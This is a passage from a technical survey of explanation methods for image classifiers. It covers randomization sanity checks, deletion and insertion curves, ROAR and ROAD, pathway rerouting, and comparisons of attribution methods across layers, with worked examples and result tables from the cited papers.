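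They also tested some remedies for class insensitivity. Using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below makes VGG-16 maps change when the weights are randomized, but the fully connected layers can then only brighten or darken regions of the map, not change which details stand out within a region. Contrastive methods distinguish classes better, but the layers below their subtraction step still converge.

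*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives a single explanation for the behavior of guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule. Both methods delete terms that would lower the sum of the layer's activations times the backward signals. In the earlier example with the contributions 3 and −2, this sum is 1 with both terms and 3 without the negative one. Deleting these terms makes the pattern of the backward signals more like that of the activations. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map approaches the input in a random network with one hidden layer, under weaker assumptions about the weights than Nie and colleagues needed.

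They conclude that these maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than scores for its parts. That is a reasonable description of the maps, but it means they concede the main criticism, because someone who wants to know why "tiger cat" scored higher than "boxer" needs scores that depend on the class.

### The most and the least likely class

Rebuffi and colleagues tested class dependence without randomizing anything. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed one map for the class to which VGG-16 gave the highest probability and another for the class with the lowest, then measured the rank correlation between the two maps at several layers.

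| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | close to 1 at all layers |
| Excitation backpropagation | close to 1 at all layers |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | closest to 0 |
| Gradient summed over channels, gradient × activation, Grad-CAM | negative |

Excitation backpropagation uses the z-plus rule, so its result fits the theory of rank-one convergence, including the suspected effect on the late layers of VGG-16.

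Rebuffi and colleagues consider a correlation of zero ideal, because the least likely class is not in the photograph and its map should be uninformative. But zero may not be ideal, because a floppy ear can count for "Welsh corgi" and against "black widow", and a method that keeps signs should then give it opposite scores in the two maps. A negative correlation may reflect this, as Rebuffi and colleagues partly acknowledge when they attribute it to opposing relationships the network has learned. Two maps of random noise would also score zero. The test is therefore better for exposing methods that score near 1 than for ranking the rest.

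To make any method more sensitive to the class, they propose meta-saliency, which takes one small training step towards the explained class before computing the map. With θ for the weights and ℓ for the loss on that class, they start from the loss after a step of size ε:

ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ε · ‖∇ℓ‖².

The gradient of the right-hand side contains second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Estimating them from the difference between two ordinary gradients makes most terms cancel and leaves

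∇ℓ(θ′), with θ′ = θ − 2ε∇ℓ(θ).

In practice, software updates the weights once, computes the usual map with the new weights, and then restores the original weights. This requires one extra forward and backward pass.

With ε = 0.001, meta-saliency moved the correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods, and the example photograph's map for the least likely class looked more random. But the map now describes a slightly different network, one that has just been trained towards the class being explained. Meta-saliency also did slightly worse in a weight randomization test on a photograph of a terrier, where more layers had to be randomized before its map lost its structure than before the uncorrected map did.

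### What a randomized network keeps

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that a correct map should often persist when part of the network is randomized. Suppose we split the network as before, so that f = g∘h, and randomize only g. If h does not respond to a patch of lake surface, no g can make the output depend on that patch, so a correct pixel map gives it a score of zero both before and after g is randomized.

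Regions of the layer with large activations also tend to stay bright in the map after randomization. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, with random weights, if the first group's total contribution to the next unit is positive, the second group's total contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%.

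Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when weights are randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, because the skip connection carried most of the signal around the random weights. Their LRP map also barely changed, and a completely different map would have misrepresented this network.

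They also show that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.02 and C₂ = 0.0009, the factor is about 0.02, an excellent score for maps that contain no information. Some of the plain gradient's success may come from this, since its maps are noisy before anyone randomizes the network.

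Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. This seems right, but it is no defense of the methods that failed the class tests. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random one, and found an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Noise may have lowered the scores of the other methods, but the converging methods produced nearly identical maps for different classes of the same, fully trained network.

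### When the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace some failures to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so trained and random networks may both produce maps of the digit, and both maps would look correct. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

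They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a map of everything in the image. In one, they joined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label always came from the first group. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network covered both photographs.

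This proves that guided backpropagation can depend on the trained weights. But the network could learn to suppress the second group in its convolutional layers, since those classes never determined the label. Nie and colleagues' theory also predicts that guided backpropagation would show this filtering. A harder test would use one network that recognises both the espresso and the baboon, and compute a map for each. Yona and Greenfeld did not run this test, so their result does not conflict with the failures in the class tests.

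They also conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer either method, since both pass it on their tasks, and that this minimum requirement may be too weak to distinguish most methods.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and compares how complex the maps are before and after randomizing the whole network. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to satellite and aerial images, gives the formula as

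(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained),

where ξ is a measure of complexity such as entropy. If the complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25.

With the new score, a method no longer does well merely by producing unrelated noise in both networks, because the complexity of its maps then stays about the same. But the score may be too high for guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found that the method's map for a random VGG-16 reproduces every fine detail of the photograph, while its map for the trained network leaves out much of the background. The map's complexity could therefore rise after randomization, even though the map doesn't depend on the class in either network.

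The same 2025 study also uses SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for another class. According to the study, the two maps can be very similar when a class they share dominates both. In that case, high similarity reflects the image and its labels as well as the method.

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the pixels upwards might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations that otherwise remain. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a perturbation method in both directions and also one layer at a time. In both directions, the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer and found more similarity when measured by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation, so the choice of measure still affects the result.

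*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists weight randomization as a measure of fidelity to the model. This overstates what the test shows, because random noise can pass it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use the test more modestly. They train a second network to produce maps that score well when pixels are added or removed in order of importance, and report a pass on the randomization test alongside those scores.

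## Testing faithfulness by deletion, insertion and retraining

A map that passes the sanity checks depends on the trained network, but it may still give the highest scores to the wrong pixels. The usual test is to remove pixels in order of their scores and record how the class probability changes. Several results in earlier sections come from these tests and are hard to interpret, because removing pixels damages the image as well as taking away evidence, and because coarse and fine maps remove very different sets of pixels.

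### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose we divide an image into four patches and remove them one at a time, starting with the patch that has the highest score. The class probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion score is the area under this curve when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the probabilities at the two ends of each step gives

(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.325.

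A worse ranking of the same patches might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, with an area of 0.65. A lower deletion score is better because it means the probability fell early.

Insertion starts from an image without detail and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores as an alternative to localization tests, which penalize a map for highlighting the road even if the network used the road to recognise a car. They delete pixels by setting them to a constant, and insert them into a blurred copy of the image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.677, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE.

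A good insertion score doesn't guarantee a good deletion score. Suppose patches A and B are each enough to give a probability of 0.9, C and D are irrelevant, and the probability without A and B is 0.1. The orders ABCD and ACDB both have an insertion score of 0.8. Their deletion scores are 0.4 and 0.8, because the second order leaves B in place until the end.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine both scores. Deletion therefore mostly tests images close to the original, and insertion mostly tests images close to the blank starting point. In that paper's insertion test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, gradient × activation at the pixels did worse than a random ranking on three of four networks. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*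 (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The areas they report therefore cover different parts of the curve.

### Average drop and average increase

Studies of Grad-CAM and its successors often use a test with a single step. They multiply the image by the map, as *Shap-CAM* (2022) describes, and run the network on the result. Let Yᵢ be the class probability for the full image i and Oᵢ the probability for the masked one. Over N images,

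average drop = (100/N) · Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ
average increase = (100/N) · (number of images with Oᵢ > Yᵢ).

If masking lowers one image's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises another's from 0.5 to 0.7, the average drop is 12.5% and the average increase is 50%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported an average drop on ImageNet of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM.

Neither measure penalizes a map for keeping too much of the image. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) shows this with Fake-CAM, a map that keeps everything except one corner. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's average drop was 0.15%, compared with 66.4% for Grad-CAM, and its average increase was 45.5%, compared with 5.9%. The increase is close to 50% because a tiny change raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. Part of Grad-CAM++'s advantage may therefore come from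 highlighting larger areas. Keeping a fixed share of the pixels, as Qiu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did, prevents a map from scoring better by keeping more of the image.

### Lost evidence or a strange image

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the network can't handle the alteration, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

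In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

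Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains from scratch on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Lower accuracy is better because it means the map found pixels the new network needed.

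| Ranking | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel edge detector | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad, squared gradients | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 39.2 | 10.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal, partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores, which put pixels with large negative scores last. Squaring the scores made the basic methods slightly better than random. Averaging the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image, or taking the variance of the gradients, helped far more. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, but could not explain why they work so well.

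As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, retraining produces a different network from the one the maps explain. They argue that if the accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. In Lundstrom and colleagues' photograph with two traffic lights, a map might correctly show that a network relied on the right-hand light. If that light were removed, a new network could learn to use the left-hand one. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are irreplaceable for learning the task, so a faithful map can fail the test.

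### When the holes show the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the highest-scoring pixels in a good map removes the object but leaves a grey hole on the same side, so the new network still classifies every image correctly and the map gets a bad score.

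They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after removal, and let I(a; b) be the amount of information that a and b share. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third corrects for it. If every removed pixel is the same recognisable grey, the mask can be recovered from the image and the correction is zero.

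This leak may help explain why the edge detector and the gradient did worse than random removal in ROAR. Both tend to remove pixels along edges, so the holes can trace the object's outline.

ROAD (RemOve And Debias), the alternative by Rong and colleagues, makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this fill, the results did not differ significantly with and without retraining, so ROAD skips retraining. This cuts computation by up to 99% and means that the test uses the original network.

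### Connected regions and scattered pixels

The choice of layer strongly affects a map's score in these tests. A map from the last convolutional layer has smooth peaks, so in a 224 × 224 image its top 10% of pixels may form one region about 71 pixels wide. The top 10% of a noisy pixel map are scattered, so nearly every missing pixel has intact neighbours from which a network can estimate its value.

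In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show how much this matters by removing pixels without using any network to choose them. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species, removing either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area.

| Removed | Accuracy, single pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
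| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither ranking contains any information about a network, but at 90% the rectangle scores 57 points better.

They then blurred the maps of nine attribution methods and control rankings with a Gaussian about one pixel wide. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, across three datasets and three removal levels. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. Among unprocessed maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth.

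A blurred map can still be a better ranking than the original, because blurring also averages out noise. The experiment shows only that a better score doesn't by itself prove that a map is more faithful. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation next to its score.

Smoothness probably explains much of Grad-CAM's success in ROAR. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* found that Grad-CAM clearly beat pixel-level gradient methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels, as selected by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, did not lower the accuracy. Grad-CAM did slightly better than an information bottleneck applied at the input, but smoothing the bottleneck's maps eliminated the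 difference.

Without retraining, resolution pulls the two scores in opposite directions. Scattered holes disrupt the network quickly, which improves deletion, but scattered pixels on an empty canvas rarely form anything recognisable, which hurts insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports this trade-off for a perturbation method, where a finer grid improved deletion and a coarser one improved insertion. It also appears among gradient methods in the ImageNet results of Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, who used a constant canvas for both tests:

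| Map | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.119 | 0.553 | 0.142 |

Of the five methods, integrated gradients scores best on deletion and worst on insertion. Reporting only one of these scores can therefore make either the pixel maps or the Grad-CAM maps look better, depending on which score is chosen.

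A map from an intermediate layer explains g, the part of the network above that layer, but removing pixels also changes what the layers below compute. HiResCAM's map at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 is exact, but it can still do badly in a deletion test, because the pixels under a location affect many other units, and the location's own units respond to pixels far outside its cell.

### The same output by a different route

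Zhang and McMillan point out that a partly restored image may get a high class probability because it activates hidden-layer channels that played little part in classifying the original photograph. They call this pathway rerouting. Insertion tests can't detect it because they record only the network's output.

An optimizer called EQO, written to provoke rerouting, searches for the map with the best insertion curve. It adjusts five nested soft masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, so that each maximizes the class logit, then averages them into one map. The resulting maps are fragmented and noisy, but they had higher insertion scores than those from any other method tested.

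Their measure of rerouting, ρ, starts from the unaltered photograph. They switch off channels in the last convolutional layer, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the class probability most, until the probability has halved. They then repeat the whole insertion test with these channels off:

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / ordinary insertion score.

If ρ is close to 1, the classification of the restored images hardly depended on the channels that supported the original classification. Switching off the same number of random channels gave values of about 0.995 for every method. The table shows results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

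| Map | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, ρ | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.39 | 0.563 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.36 | 0.480 | 0.38 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.79 | 0.849 | 0.82 |
| EQO, loose filter | 0.566 | 0.42 | 0.626 | 0.46 |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.512 | 0.36 | 0.590 | 0.42 |

The gap between EQO and the other methods also appeared when Zhang and McMillan chose the channels from two earlier layers of VGG-16. Grad-CAM doesn't obviously benefit from using the same layer as the test, since RISE has a lower ρ without using the network's internal layers.

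The filters in the last two rows are versions of ClipGrad, which changes the backward pass during the search. The strict version blocks any update that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph. The loose version blocks only updates that would raise the activations of units that were off on that photograph. On VGG-16, EQO's lead over Grad-CAM shrinks from 0.28 to 0.06 with the strict filter and to 0.11 with the loose one. Most of that lead therefore depended on moving hidden activations away from their original values.

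A high ρ could also arise because EQO maximizes the logit, while ρ compares probabilities, which flatten out near 1. Suppose only two classes compete and the explained class's logit is higher by 3. Its probability is 0.95, and losing that lead lowers it to 0.5. If an optimized image gives the class a lead of 10, losing 3 leaves a probability of 0.999. The optimized image would then have a much higher ρ even though its lead fell by the same amount. Computing ρ from logits would help to separate this effect from rerouting.

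In a second test that avoids the problem, Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on a completely black image and tried to produce each of the other 999 ImageNet classes in turn. They succeeded for 94.7% of the classes on VGG-16 and 97.1% on ResNet-50. The image contained no evidence for any class, but a mask that mixes black with the grey replacement colour can create a pattern that the network recognises. With the strict filter, the success rate fell to 0.1% on both networks.

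They also compared the hidden activations directly, with less clear results. On VGG-16, the similarity in direction to the original activations was 0.34 for EQO and only 0.26 for integrated gradients, whose ρ was 0.36. This conflicts with their report that EQO's similarity is lower than that of the comparison methods. Scattered pixels can also fail to recreate the original activations without producing the class through different ones. The size of the activation error separates the methods better, at 3.6 for EQO, 1.2 for integrated gradients and 0.6 for Grad-CAM++.

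A map can have a low ρ and still be poor. The plain gradient had a ρ of 0.34 on VGG-16, lower than Grad-CAM's, but its insertion score was less than half of Grad-CAM's. Zhang and McMillan did not test whether ROAD's less visible fill would prevent rerouting.

### Optimizing the curves directly

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce their maps, with the area under the insertion curve as the objective. The method, Ra-NEM, uses 10,000 ImageNet images for training, takes the classifier's hidden activations as input, and keeps the classifier fixed. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the predicted class. The insertion score is the average of this probability over all values of k. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful derivative, so the backward pass uses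 a smooth approximation.

Optimizing insertion does not always optimize ordinary deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, even if both use the same replacement for missing pixels. The example with patches A and B shows this, and results on real networks confirm it, since EQO had the best insertion scores on ImageNet but the worst deletion scores. Møller and colleagues state that optimizing insertion does optimize deletion, but their formula for deletion removes the least important pixels first, which is insertion in reverse.

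The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet images. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network.

| Map | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 |

Ra-NEM clearly beats the gradient maps on two networks but ranks only fifth of nine methods on VGG-16, behind Grad-CAM++. Its scores are therefore only a lower bound on the optimum. Møller and colleagues suspect that the network that predicts Ra-NEM's maps sometimes picks the wrong area because it cannot test each map on the image.

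The comparison of Ra-NEM with FORGrad, the frequency filter by Muzellec and colleagues, overstates Ra-NEM's advantage because it sets Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 on ResNet-50 beside the gradient methods' averages over four networks. Ra-NEM's own average is 0.494, compared with 0.407 for integrated gradients filtered with FORGrad.

An image of 50,176 pixels has too many possible orderings to find the best one by trying them all. A single map may not even be able to reach the best score at every step. If patch A is the best single patch but B and C are the best pair, no ranking contains both solutions, because the top two patches must include the top one. Searches that test the image directly come closer to the insertion limit than Grad-CAM does. EQO reached 0.849 on ResNet-50, and Gu and colleagues reached a similar value on ResNet-101 with 64 regions, while Grad-CAM scored 0.563 in Zhang and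 McMillan's test. The ClipGrad results suggest that much of this gap is not due to a flaw in Grad-CAM, since closing it required activations that the original photograph does not produce.

The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when Møller and colleagues filled the holes with zeros in both tests and 0.261 when they used blur. It beat RISE and integrated gradients either way. Scores can differ even more between studies. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, insertion minus deletion is 0.397 in Møller and colleagues' results and 0.089 in Zhang and McMillan's. One likely reason is that Møller and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image, which gives scattered pixels some context, while Zhang and McMillan used an empty canvas.

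## Comparing methods at the same layer

Many of the comparisons so far are between a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer and a gradient or integrated gradients map from the pixels. The maps differ in depth as well as method, which favours Grad-CAM because it has less of the network to explain.

Rao and colleagues separated the effect of the attribution method from the effect of the layer by running every method at several depths of the same network. They began in 2022 with VGG-11 and ResNet-18 and later added VGG-19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet.

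### Four photographs in one image

The test images are 2 × 2 grids of photographs, each of which the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99 on its own. In the basic test, the grid pointing game, the four photographs show four different classes. A method explains the logit of one of them, and its score is

L = positive attribution in that photograph's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

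If the positive scores add up to 6 in the target cell and 4 elsewhere, L is 0.6. For a uniform map, L is 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps for each method and setting. The table summarizes their results for VGG-19.

| Method | At the pixels | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation, integrated gradients | close to chance | about as good as Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | usually below chance | good |
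| Occlusion | good on about half the grids | about as good as Grad-CAM |
| RISE | good on about half the grids | still poor on about half |
| LRP, z-plus rule in most convolutional layers | good | good |

All seven networks showed the same trends when the researchers computed attributions at different layers. Gradient × activation and integrated gradients improved steadily towards the last layer. Grad-CAM performed poorly until close to the last layer, as expected from its single weight per channel. Much of Grad-CAM's usual lead over integrated gradients therefore comes from the layer at which people compute it.

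For five of the seven networks, however, the agreement at the last layer is mathematically guaranteed. The ResNets and GoogLeNet have the same simple head as CAM, so the derivative is the same at every location in a channel. Gradient × activation, Grad-CAM, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore give the same positive scores. The methods could have differed only on the two VGG networks, which have three fully connected layers.

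With the simple head, the gradient at that layer doesn't vary by location, so a map of the gradient alone is uniform and scores exactly at chance. The gradient indicates which channels matter for the class, and all the spatial information comes from the activations.

A method can score low on a grid even when its map correctly shows what the network used. In one grid with two breeds of dog, occlusion highlighted both dogs when explaining the logit for one breed. Covering the second dog did lower that logit, because the two dogs share low-level features. To look for such cases systematically, Rao and colleagues sorted each method's maps from best to worst and averaged them within groups. Every method did badly on some grids, and in many of these the map highlighted features in another photograph that the network may well have used.

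### Cells that cannot affect the output

To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues built a second test, DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The logit for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong.

They also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner. A method that only detects resemblance to the class will highlight this photograph, even though it has no effect on the logit.

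In the earlier two-location example, Grad-CAM gave half the credit to the location that the head ignores, and gradient × activation gave it none. The twin has the same role as that location, and the experiments had similar results. At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM credited the twin and did worse than in the basic grid test. Gradient × activation, integrated gradients and LayerCAM, which keep the gradients separate by location, were nearly perfect. Occlusion also did well, but RISE's random masks made its results noisy.

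DiFull is an artificial arrangement, so Rao and colleagues added a milder version, DiPart, in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid. Each head can then receive information from a neighbouring cell if its receptive field reaches that far. The results were very similar to those from DiFull. Gradient-based maps at the pixels spread a little across cell borders, as they should in DiPart.

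DiFull can't test how a method distributes scores within the target cell. A map that puts all its attribution on a patch of sky in the target photograph gets a perfect score. Methods that use true derivatives also pass automatically, even with random weights, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected unit is zero. Rao and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient. The test is good at exposing methods that break the insensitivity axiom, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method explains the decision well.

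### LRP at different values of gamma

LRP was the only method that scored well at every depth, but this depended on its settings. Rao and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional ones, with γ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 or infinity (the z-plus rule). LRP localized poorly with the values up to 0.01, especially at the pixels, and scored well at all depths with the values from 0.1 upwards.

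The earlier example with contributions of 3 and −2 shows what γ changes. A relevance of 1 divides as follows:

| γ | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | −1.94 |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | −1.54 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 |

At 0.01, the opposing amounts are almost as large as at 0. If amounts this large keep splitting and recombining through VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers, positive and negative scores end up mixed throughout the image.

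Rao and colleagues offer a similar explanation. If only positive contributions pass down, relevance keeps the sign it had at the last layer. The epsilon rule already localizes well there, so the pixel map also separates the cells well. The high score at the pixels is therefore partly due to last-layer localization carried down to a finer resolution, much like FG-CAM's stable maps. The grid score also ignores negative attributions, so it doesn't penalize LRP for dropping negative contributions.

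### The same predictions from a different head

Even with the method and layer fixed, the grid score can change without any change in the network's predictions. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, kept the convolutional layers frozen and changed only the linear layer that computes the logits. If w_c is the weight vector for class c and a is the layer's input, they replace every w_c with

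w_c + Δw,

using the same Δw for all classes. Every logit then rises by Δw · a, and the softmax probabilities stay the same. In their example, the LRP maps for "bighorn" had a grid score of 65.7% with one head and 11.9% with an equivalent one.

The effect is easy to reproduce with gradient × activation. If the positive scores total 6 in the target cell and 4 in the other cells, the grid score is 0.6. If Δw then adds 20 to the other cells by increasing the weight of channels active only there, the grid score drops to 0.2. Explaining the difference between two logits would cancel this addition, as it would any amount common to all logits.

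The ordinary cross-entropy loss doesn't favour either head, because it depends only on the probabilities. Gairola and colleagues therefore also trained heads with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately and penalizes a high logit for an absent class. These heads gave better localization with LRP, integrated gradients, gradient × activation, Grad-CAM and several other methods. Differences in grid scores between networks may therefore come from their training losses.

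### Combining maps from several layers

If late maps are class-specific and early maps show more detail, combining them might work better than using either alone. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's peak falls on or near the object. They computed a map for every class present in each image of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and averaged the hit rates across classes. In the test set's "difficult" subset, the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

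They combined the maps m_j of the different layers either as a weighted sum or as a weighted product,

M = Σ_j γ_j · m_j or M = Π_j m_j^γ_j,

where γ_j is now the weight of layer j. They tried four ways to set the weights: equal for all layers, rising steadily with depth, proportional to how well a linear classifier recognises the classes from the layer's activations, and proportional to how much those activations vary between images.

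Suppose a late map gives 0.8 to both a cat's head and the wall beside it, and 0.1 to a distant chair. An early map gives 0.9 to the head and the chair, which both have sharp edges, and 0.1 to the wall. If each map has a weight of 0.5, their weighted product is 0.85 for the head, 0.28 for the wall and 0.30 for the chair. Their weighted sum is also 0.85 for the head, but it is higher for the wall and the chair, at 0.45 and 0.50.

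The table gives the hit rates in percent on the difficult images, for each method's best single layer and its best combination.

| Method | VGG-16, one layer | VGG-16, combined | ResNet-50, one layer | ResNet-50, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 74.5 | 77.4 | 81.9 | 83.8 |
| Selective NormGrad | 72.6 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Gradient | 66.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 69.4 |
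| NormGrad | 64.8 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 67.0 | 65.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 53.0 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 63.4 |

Only gradient × activation and selective NormGrad improved on both networks. These two methods multiply each activation by its own derivative, so their early maps still depend on the class. Grad-CAM lost 6 points on VGG-16, where its early maps add mostly errors.

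Rebuffi and colleagues chose the best of eight ways to combine layers using the same images on which they report results. This favours combining, so gains of half a point may come from the selection alone. The gain for gradient × activation on VGG-16 is more convincing, because four of the eight combinations, all giving more weight to late layers, raised its hit rate by 2 to 3 points. Equal weights changed the hit rate by less than a point. Weights based on how much the activations vary lowered it by about 7 points, because activations vary less in VGG-16's last two layers and those layers therefore got less weight.

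### Newer ways to combine layers

In *Integrative CAM*, Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) choose the layers separately for each image. They make several copies of the image with added noise and missing pixels, score each layer from its gradients and activations on these copies, and keep the highest-scoring layers that together account for 95% of the total score. The final map is a weighted sum of the maps from these layers. This rule replaces trial and error, but it compares magnitudes between layers, which Molchanov and colleagues' pruning experiments showed can be misleading.

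RefineCAM, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, multiplies the map at a chosen layer by the maps from deeper layers, so a location stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. This can remove false highlights but can't restore relevant regions that are missing from a deeper map.

The researchers measured the result with a score of their own called ARCC. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers, and so is low whenever one of them is low:

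- the ROAD score, here the class probability after removing the least important pixels minus the probability after removing the most important ones;
- coherency, the correlation between the map and a new map for the image masked by it;
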